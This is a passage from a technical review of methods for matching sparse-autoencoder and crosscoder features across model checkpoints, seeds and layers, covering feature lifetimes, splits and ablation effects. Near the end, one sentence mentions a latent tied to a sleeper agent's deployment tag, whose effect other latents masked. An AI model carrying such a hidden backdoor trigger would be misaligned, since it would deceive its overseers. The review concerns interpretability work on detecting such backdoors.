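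The cutoff of 0.3 is harder to justify. *Learning to Read Out*, which uses the same gate and penalty, points out that multiplying all of a latent's decoder norms by a constant and dividing its values by the same constant doesn't change the fit. A latent with norm 0.2 and value 10 contributes as much as one with norm 0.4 and value 5. If those norms held at every snapshot, the first latent would have a lifetime of 0 and the second a lifetime of 32. Dividing each latent's norms by their maximum would solve this. Ge and colleagues do so in their charts of individual latents, but their lifetime formula uses the plain norm.

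The choice of snapshots can also determine which feature histories appear. When *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder to the output weights of Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. Fitting the crosscoder only to snapshots from step 256 onwards reduced the share to 0.02%. The early features may well have been real, but the second fit left out the snapshots where they were strongest. The shares also varied with the dictionary's width and sparsity.

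### One latent with two directions

Ge and colleagues compared each emergent latent's directions at different snapshots. Around step 1,000, most directions became nearly orthogonal to what they had been before. They then turned more gradually, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the change.

A crosscoder can describe such a change with one latent, because each snapshot has its own decoder. That latent counts as one feature if features are identified by firing pattern. A researcher who instead matched directions with a cutoff of 0.7 would count two features and conclude that one had disappeared and the other had appeared.

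The crosscoder result is partly an assumption, though, because the design makes all snapshots share one set of latent values. The classifiers would provide better evidence because they use one snapshot at a time. If a classifier can identify the tokens on which a latent fires from the step 512 activations alone, the model already represented that distinction before the directions changed.

For many emergent latents, the two criteria may not conflict. These latents by definition have low norms before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short vector means little. If a latent's norm was 0.02 at step 512, we would naturally conclude under either criterion that the feature was hardly there. The criteria do conflict for latents whose vectors are long both before and after the change. Initialization features are the obvious candidates, but the published average covers only emergent ones.

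Ge and colleagues initialize all 32 decoders with the same matrix, so each latent starts with the same direction at every snapshot. This shared starting point could explain some of the later similarity, but it cannot explain the near-orthogonality.

There is also evidence that the model itself changes. *Learning to Read Out* measured when the output weights of three Pythia models reorganised most. Of the 21 dictionaries fitted to them, 20 gave the same window, from step 512 to about step 1,600, and the other gave a neighbouring window. In measures that use no dictionary, the largest movement came just before this window. These weights are different from the layers Ge and colleagues studied, but the timing agrees.

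We don't know whether the activation space rotated as a whole. McCann fitted a rotation between checkpoints of Pythia-70m, but started from step 3,000, after the change. Fitting one between steps 512 and 2,000 would show how much of the apparent turnover in features is a change of coordinates.

### One direction with several latents

Different latents can also fire on the same kind of text at different points in training. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each exists for one continuous stretch of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly, and the three stretches don't overlap.

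Ge and colleagues searched crosscoders of different sizes for latents whose directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this feature. After step 2,000, almost every snapshot had exactly one such latent, but larger dictionaries used more latents in total to cover the run, and so produced more apparent deaths. Matching by direction gives one long-lived feature where the crosscoder gives three short-lived ones.

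Ge and colleagues argued that a crosscoder should rarely split a feature this way because it wastes space. A larger dictionary has more space, so the result fits their argument. They found such splits mainly among latents that fire often, and think that slight changes in firing during training make separate latents worthwhile.

A grammar task shows why this matters for claims about what a model uses. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to find the plural subject and ignore "desk". Ge and colleagues estimated each latent's contribution at every snapshot by comparing sentences with singular and plural subjects. Three latents took turns as the largest contributor:

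| Latent | What it fires on |
|---|---|
| 68813 | Compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk" |
| 50159 | The ends of such phrases |
| 69636 | The ends of such phrases, more accurately |

Ge and colleagues conclude that the model improved its mechanism by replacing components. That may be right for the change from feature 68813 to the others, since 68813 fires on different things than they do. But 50159 and 69636 have nearly the same description, so they could be one feature that became more accurate and received a new number. Comparing their directions at the snapshots where one takes over from the other would help determine whether they are the same feature.

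Someone who followed only latent 50159 would conclude that the model had stopped detecting the ends of these phrases, although another latent was detecting them. Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few tens of the top latents together was enough to disrupt the task at every snapshot.

### Shares of effect

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked latents across checkpoints by their effect on a task instead of their decoder norm. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around the points where subject–verb agreement accuracy or the model's activations changed most.

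For each sentence, let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the correct one. The indirect effect of latent i at checkpoint c is the change in m when its value is set to zero:

IEᵢ,c = m(latent i removed) − m(latent i kept).

A positive effect means that the latent helps the model to choose correctly. The relative indirect effect is the latent's share at each checkpoint:

RelIEᵢ,c = |IEᵢ,c| / (|IEᵢ,₁| + |IEᵢ,₂| + |IEᵢ,₃|).

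A latent in BLOOM that fires on relative pronouns in several languages has shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so its effect is nearly constant. In Pythia, a latent for prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

Computing every effect exactly would take one intervention per latent, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. To check the estimates, they removed the ten most important latents one at a time in pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with relative decoder norm. The gap was smaller in OLMo, and decoder norm did slightly better for one pair of checkpoints. A feature's presence, as measured by decoder norm, is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether the model uses the feature.

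The shares leave out the size of the effects. Effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6 give shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the latent look specific to the last checkpoint even though its effect at the first two never changed.

### Whether latent 3852 lapsed and returned

Latent 3852 in the Pythia crosscoder fires on "man", usually as a noun but sometimes in words such as "manned". Its shares of effect are 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. The model appears to have used this feature, stopped using it, and then started again.

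Different effects can produce almost the same shares:

| Effects at the three checkpoints | Shares | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | The effect lapsed and returned |
| 0.52, 0.01, −0.46 | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | The latent helped at first and later did harm |
| 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, with values below 0.1 set to zero | 0.52, 0.00, 0.48 | The effect dipped slightly |

The second row is possible because the formula ignores the sign, so an effect that gradually reverses looks like a lapse when it passes through zero. The third row is possible because Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero. This cutoff can't explain latent 3852, whose middle share is slightly above zero, but it could explain other latents whose middle share is exactly zero.

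Even if the effect did lapse, the model may still have had the feature. This crosscoder doesn't gate each checkpoint separately, so latent 3852 has the same value on a given token at all three. Its decoder norm at 4 billion tokens would be more informative. If the norm was near zero, the model may have lost the feature, or another latent may have represented it for a while, as happened with repeated text. If the norm was high, the model still represented "man" but didn't use it to choose the verb.

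The two-checkpoint crosscoders support the fall but not the return. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a latent for words starting with "man" had only 10% of its effect at the later checkpoint. In the one for 4 and 286 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues identified no "man" latent among the most important ones. This is weak evidence against a return, because they listed only the top latents and could not interpret several of those.

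Pythia's 286 billion tokens correspond to 143,000 steps, so 1 billion tokens is about step 500 and 4 billion is about step 2,000. The apparent lapse therefore also comes just after most directions changed, and there is no checkpoint between step 2,000 and the end of training to show when the effect returned.

Bayazit and colleagues note that latents shared by the first and last checkpoints are rare and usually hard to interpret. Another of these shared latents fires on line breaks. The obvious next tests would be to train a linear classifier for "man" on the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and to train a crosscoder on more checkpoints. So far, latent 3852 shows that a latent's measured effect can nearly vanish and then recover, but it doesn't show that the feature itself can do so.

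### Fading in a model that learns one task after another

Training on a new task often makes a network worse at old ones. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn and fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting versions. They did this with four seeds. For each task, they followed the five latents that mattered most just after the model had learned it.

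As accuracy on old tasks fell, the decoder norms of these latents generally shrank, but their directions overlapped little more than before. Masip and colleagues tested whether the model was merely reading outdated directions by building a new output layer from the latents' current directions. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others. They conclude that most of the features had faded.

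The way Masip and colleagues chose latents may exaggerate the fading. Their measure of importance rises with the decoder norm, so they tended to pick latents whose norms were high at the snapshot they were examining, and some later decline was likely. They also report that all the latents stayed active, but the five models share one set of activations, so this doesn't show that the later models still had the features. They say that nobody has tested how much their conclusions depend on the particular crosscoder.

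### Other seeds and other penalties

Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder from three seeds, but they used the seeds to average reconstruction statistics, not to see whether latents such as 3852 reappear. Ge and colleagues report no comparison between seeds.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents from three seeds on Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the end of training. About 70% of latents had a match in a crosscoder from another seed, so the seed floor, the share of latents left unmatched when only the seed changes, is about 30%. Among the 50 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction, only 2.7% had a match.

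The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each crosscoder builds this direction from a different set of latents, and those latents dominate the ranking. When Delisle and Tan handled the direction separately, the match rate for the top 50 rose to 93%, while the rate for the whole dictionary hardly changed. Rankings by effect on a grammar task may be less affected, because comparing two versions of a sentence cancels much of what they share, but a high rank still doesn't guarantee that a latent is reproducible.

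The share of latents that seem to disappear during pretraining also depends on the sparsity penalty. Delisle and Tan counted latents that were present at step 71,000 and absent at the end, treating a latent as absent if its relative decoder norm was below 0.1. With the weakest penalty, 13.4% of latents seemed to disappear. With penalties three and ten times as strong, 0.15% and 0.10% did, and with a TopK crosscoder none did. Few researchers would use the weakest-penalty dictionary, which had about 2,400 latents active on each token. But the model was the same in every case, so the differences came from how the dictionaries were trained.

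Researchers can check lifetimes with fairly little work by training a second crosscoder from a different seed. Each latent has one set of activation values for all snapshots, so they have to match the two dictionaries only once. If matched latents have similar lifetimes in both, the lifetimes are at least not an artifact of the seed.

This wouldn't remove the bias towards long lifetimes that comes from sharing an encoder. Late snapshots can determine which tokens a latent fires on, and the decoder for an early snapshot then only has to capture something that the snapshot's activations share on those tokens. The bias is limited, since many latents still have norms near zero before step 1,000 and the repeated-text latents disappear.

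One could test whether long-lived latents track surviving features by fitting a crosscoder to a sequence that joins early snapshots of one Pythia model to late snapshots of another trained from a different seed. No feature can survive the join, because the second model inherited nothing from the first. If latents persist across it nearly as often as they do in a single run, long lifetimes are evidence that models at different stages distinguish the same tokens, not that a feature survived.

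## Testing whether matched features do the same thing

Two latents can match by direction or firing pattern and still affect a model's output differently. Someone who removes a latent to change a model's behaviour therefore can't assume that removing its counterpart in another dictionary will have the same effect. The most direct tests so far compare dictionaries for one unchanged model, so any disagreement comes from the dictionaries.

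### Removing a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran such a test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP was trained to match images with text. Both cut an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch at every layer. For each combination of layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and drew 128 latents at random from each. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent with one in each of the other four dictionaries, maximising the total cosine similarity between decoder directions. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per combination.

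To remove a latent, Li subtracted its contribution from every activation at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the encoder's output changed. Li then did the same with its partner on the same images. If e is the change from removing the original latent and e′ the change from removing its partner, the error is

ε = Σ‖e′ − e‖² / Σ‖e‖²,

summed over held-out images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first.

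If both changes are equally large, their cosine must be at least 0.875 for the pair to pass. A partner whose effect has the same direction but half the size has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes. If the weaker latent comes first, the same pair has an error of 1 and fails.

The table compares the share of feature pairs that passed with the share whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities were both above 0.7, which is roughly Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

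| Encoder and layer | Latents | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |

Almost every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with high cosines failed, including 41% of those at layer 6 of DINOv2. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used a second dictionary whose directions had stayed random, so chance does not explain the passes.

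Li tested no layers between 6 and 11, so we don't know how the share changes between them. The layer itself may not explain the difference. The layer 6 dictionaries used 552 latents on an average patch, compared with 76 for the smaller layer 11 dictionaries, and denser dictionaries have often agreed less across seeds.

Li also planned to check whether latents in passing pairs keep the same name. A latent was named after an object category, such as "dog", if at least half of its activity fell within the outlines of objects in that category. Only 3 to 50 of the 640 latents in each main setting had a stable name, too few for the planned comparison. Where both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 passing pairs but also in 29 of 30 failing ones, so names this broad may not reveal differences in effect.

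### Why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough

The same error can be calculated at the layer where the latents are removed, before any later layer runs. It is then

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two firing patterns, and r is the partner's overall firing strength divided by the original's. Suppose the latents fire equally strongly and both cosines are 0.7. The error is 2 − 2 × 0.49 = 1.02. Removing nothing at all would give an error of 1, so the partner is a slightly worse substitute than doing nothing. With both cosines at 0.94, the error is 0.23.

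Li used this layer error to predict which pairs would pass the full test. The prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86, even though Li had fitted its cutoffs on separate pairs. The fitted cutoff for decoder directions was 0.96, far above the usual 0.7. Li added the layer error after seeing the first results, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of latents.

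Most of the disagreement is therefore already present in what the two latents add to the activations. In one clear exception, a pair with a layer error of 0.178 had an output error of 0.451 on images Li had not used before, so the later layers had magnified a small difference. This shortcut depends on both latents feeding into the same later layers, and latents from different checkpoints don't.

### A new seed as the unit of damage

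*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) studies how far one can compress stored activations before the SAEs trained on them get worse, and compares the damage with the effect of changing only the seed. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary retrained from a new seed recovered 23% of the latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, counting a latent as recovered if its firing correlation was above 0.9. Retraining from the same seed on identical data recovered all of them.

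Even tiny changes to the data greatly reduced recovery. Storing the activations at half precision reduced it to 60.6%. Changing one stored value in a million by the smallest possible step reduced it to 70.5%. Using the same seed for two checkpoints therefore doesn't remove retraining noise, since their activations differ by much more than these changes.

The timing of the change also mattered. A tiny change to one batch at the start of training reduced recovery to 64.7%, but a change of the same size halfway through left it at 99.9%. This may help explain why warm-started latents persist whether or not the model still has the features.

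Yeung then tested the effects of 300 latents directly by removing each one at the 32 held-out positions where it fired most strongly and recording how the model's next-token log-probabilities changed. Yeung repeated this with each latent's best match in each retrained dictionary and counted the effects as the same if the cosine between the two changes exceeded 0.9.

| Change before retraining | Firing correlation above 0.9 | Same effect | Same effect among pairs correlated above 0.9 |
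|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One value in a million, smallest step | 73.0% | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| Half precision | 63.7% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Four bits, coordinates standardised first | 38.7% | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| New seed (two runs) | 22.3–26.0% | 22.7–23.3% | 53.8–64.2% |
| Four bits, not standardised | 15.7% | 12.7% | 46.8% |

Similar numbers of latents match by firing and by effect, but they are often not the same latents. In one of the runs with a new seed, 78 of the 300 latents had a match by firing and 68 had a match with the same effect, but only 42 had both. The other 36 firing matches did not have the same effect, and 26 latents had a match with the same effect that missed the firing cutoff. An overall match rate can therefore be about right even when many of the individual matches are wrong.

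Yeung's figures are not directly comparable with Li's. A partner with three times the original effect would have a cosine of 1 and pass Yeung's test, but its error in Li's test would be 4. Yeung also measured effects only where the original latent fired strongly, so a partner that fires on a lot of unrelated text could still pass.

### Gone, or cut up differently

A latent with no single match may have split into several. To check for this, Yeung tried to rebuild each latent's activations from a weighted sum of the activations of its best-correlated partners in the new dictionary. Yeung fitted the weights on one set of tokens and counted the latent as recovered if the sum explained more than 81% of the variance on another set. With one partner, this is the same as requiring a correlation above 0.9, because 0.9² = 0.81.

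In the earlier example, a latent that fires on 800 of 10,000 tokens is replaced by one that fires on 600 of them and another that fires on the other 200. Adding the two new latents together reproduces the old one exactly. The larger new latent alone has a correlation of 0.86 with the old one and explains only 73% of its variance, which can make the old latent seem lost. If the old latent had disappeared without leaving such pieces, no weighted sum of the new latents would reproduce it.

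Few lost latents were splits of this kind. After a change of seed, using four partners instead of one raised recovery from 23% to 33%, so 13.5% of the lost latents could be rebuilt. With eight partners, recovery reached 38%. Four random partners recovered almost nothing.

Li found a similar result in the vision encoders. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 304 pairs passed with a single partner. Replacing the partner with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary raised the number to only 345.

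More than 80% of the lost latents could not be rebuilt from four partners, even though the model was the same. The rebuilding test therefore needs its own baseline across seeds before anyone uses it to compare checkpoints.

Many of the lost latents had changed rather than disappeared. Lowering the correlation cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the share of latents recovered across seeds from 23% to 59%. Lost latents also spanned much the same subspace as the unmatched latents in the new dictionary.

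The rebuilding test can also detect splits but not merges. If the old dictionary has the 200-token latent and the new dictionary has only the 800-token one, the new latent explains just 23% of the old one's variance. The old latent then seems to have vanished, although a broader latent still fires on all its tokens.

### Links that are not one-to-one

Optimal transport can describe both splits and merges. It finds the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues use it to compare whole dictionaries. They give each latent its share of its dictionary's total energy, measured as mean squared activation. The method moves these shares from one dictionary's latents to the other's, with a larger penalty for moves between less similar latents.

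If the 800-token latent always fires equally strongly, 75% of its share goes to the 600-token latent and 25% to the 200-token one. Absorption also appears as a fraction. If a "starts with L" latent loses 10% of its energy because a "lion" latent takes over some of its words, then in Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised model, 90% of its share goes to its general counterpart and 10% to the "lion" latent.

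These fractions are harder to interpret in a full dictionary, where every latent competes for the same shares. If a latent has no counterpart, the matching still assigns its share to other latents, and only the high transport cost reveals the poor match. Changes in strength can also look like splits. If a latent's share of the energy falls from 2% to 1% between checkpoints, its true counterpart can receive at most half of the old share, even if the latent fires on exactly the same tokens.

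*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to measure the distance between two individual latents in different layers. Each latent is represented by the model's activations on the tokens where the latent fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other. Two latents can therefore be close even if they fire on different tokens, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly.

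The method links each latent in the target layer to the nearest latent in the source layer, and several target latents can share one source latent. If researchers applied this to checkpoints, both parts of a split latent could link to the original. A merged latent would link to only one of its sources unless researchers also ran the matching in reverse.

Cao and colleagues tested their matches by substituting them for latents in the target layer's reconstruction, putting the reconstruction back into the model, and measuring its next-token loss. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 58.6% of their pairs similar, compared with 20.4% of pairs matched by decoder cosine. The two methods gave almost identical losses after substitution, at 2.74784 and 2.74774 respectively.

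The loss therefore couldn't distinguish two methods whose matches looked very different in quality. Averages over ordinary text can hide what happens to individual latents. Li's comparison avoids this problem by measuring each latent's error relative to the size of its own effect.

### Causal links that cosine misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how latents in one layer influence latents in the next. They trained dictionaries on layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M and on the output of layer 8's feed-forward block. They then removed a feed-forward latent at tokens where a particular layer 7 latent was also active, and measured the change in a layer 8 latent. They called the effect strong if the layer 8 latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

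The layer 8 latent's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both of the other directions in 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases. The share was 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model.

These results show that a low cosine between latents in adjacent layers is poor evidence that they have no causal connection. The percentages do not measure how often the same feature has a low cosine across layers, because a latent can activate a different feature in the next layer, as a latent for the Eiffel Tower might activate one for Paris. A high cosine was still informative. When the feed-forward and layer 8 directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of cases were strong, compared with 14.5% overall.

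### An old feature with a new effect

A latent's effect on the output depends on the later layers, which also change during training. A feature's effect can therefore change even if its direction and firing pattern stay the same.

Suppose the activation is (3, 0), the latent's direction is (1, 0), and the next layer's weights are (2, 0). Removing the latent lowers the output by 6. If training changes the weights to (4, 0), removing it lowers the output by 12. The new effect has a cosine of 1 with the old one, so it passes Yeung's test, but it fails Li's because the error is 1. If training changes the weights to (−2, 0), the effect reverses and fails both tests. The activations are identical in all three cases.

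Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a likely real example in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned to reason step by step. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, abandoning one approach for another with words such as "wait". They ran both models on the same reasoning texts, averaged each model's activations shortly before backtracking, and subtracted that model's overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.74.

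Adding the original model's direction to the fine-tuned model produced backtracking about as reliably as adding the fine-tuned model's own. Adding either direction to the original model produced no backtracking. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two directions count as a match, but their effect on backtracking appeared only after fine-tuning. The cake latent that Kassem and colleagues studied was different, because adding its direction also changed the original model's answers.

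Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing representation a new use. However, they tested only one pair of models, and the direction they studied is also active in many contexts where no backtracking occurs. They measured its effect by counting backtracking words, so it could have other effects that the two models share.

To find out whether the feature or the later layers changed, researchers could feed the same activations into both versions of the later layers and remove the same latent each time. Any difference in effect would then come from the later layers. This works only if the two models use the same coordinates or researchers align the coordinates first.

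Effect tests also provide little evidence about features that the model represents but does not use on the test inputs. Other latents can hide the effect of the latent being tested, as the neighbours of the sleeper agent's deployment-tag latent did.

### What remains untested across checkpoints

Li and Yeung compared the effects of matched features only between dictionaries for the same model. Suvorikova and colleagues also compared dictionaries across seeds, and they reported confidence intervals for how similar the features' firing and directions were, but not their effects. The studies by Cao and colleagues and by Droste and colleagues compared features across layers.

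Bayazit and colleagues came closer by estimating each crosscoder latent's effect at several checkpoints. But the crosscoder fixes in advance which latents correspond, and they measured effects only on the model's preference for the correct verb form. Two latents could change that preference equally while affecting the model's other predictions differently. Stecher and colleagues removed persistent latents in groups, which does not test whether any individual latent kept its effect.

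Yeung's effect test could be extended to compare checkpoints without aligning their activations. Researchers would run both models on the same text, remove each model's version of the latent, and compare the changes in next-token log-probabilities. They would need a seed floor for this test, measured between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint.
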